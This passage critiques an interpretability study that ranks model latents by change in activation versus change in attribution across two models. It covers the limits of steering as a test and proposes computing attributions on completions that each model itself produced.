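Ranking latents by Δ-activation misses any latent whose effect changes while its activation stays the same. This happened with h2 when its outgoing weight changed sign. Δ-activation also ranks a latent too high if it becomes much more active without affecting the behaviour under study.

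The study is good evidence that Δ-attribution is a better filter than Δ-activation for these two behaviours. It doesn't compare attribution rankings between models, because only the activation differences involve two models. Δ-attribution uses the gradient and also completions that the researchers had sorted by behaviour. Δ-activation uses neither, so the sorting may account for part of the advantage.

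Steering is also an imperfect test of the score. Dupre la Tour and Mossing point out that the gradient alone is better suited to finding latents that could push a model towards a completion, while attribution estimates which latents did. They did not test a list chosen by gradient alone, so we can't tell from their experiments how much the activation factor helped.

One recommendation is to compute attribution on completions that the model itself produced. This makes it hard to use the same text for two models, since a completion sampled from one may be very unlikely under the other. A researcher could compute attributions for both models on completions from each, and report how well the two models' rankings agree on each set of completions.
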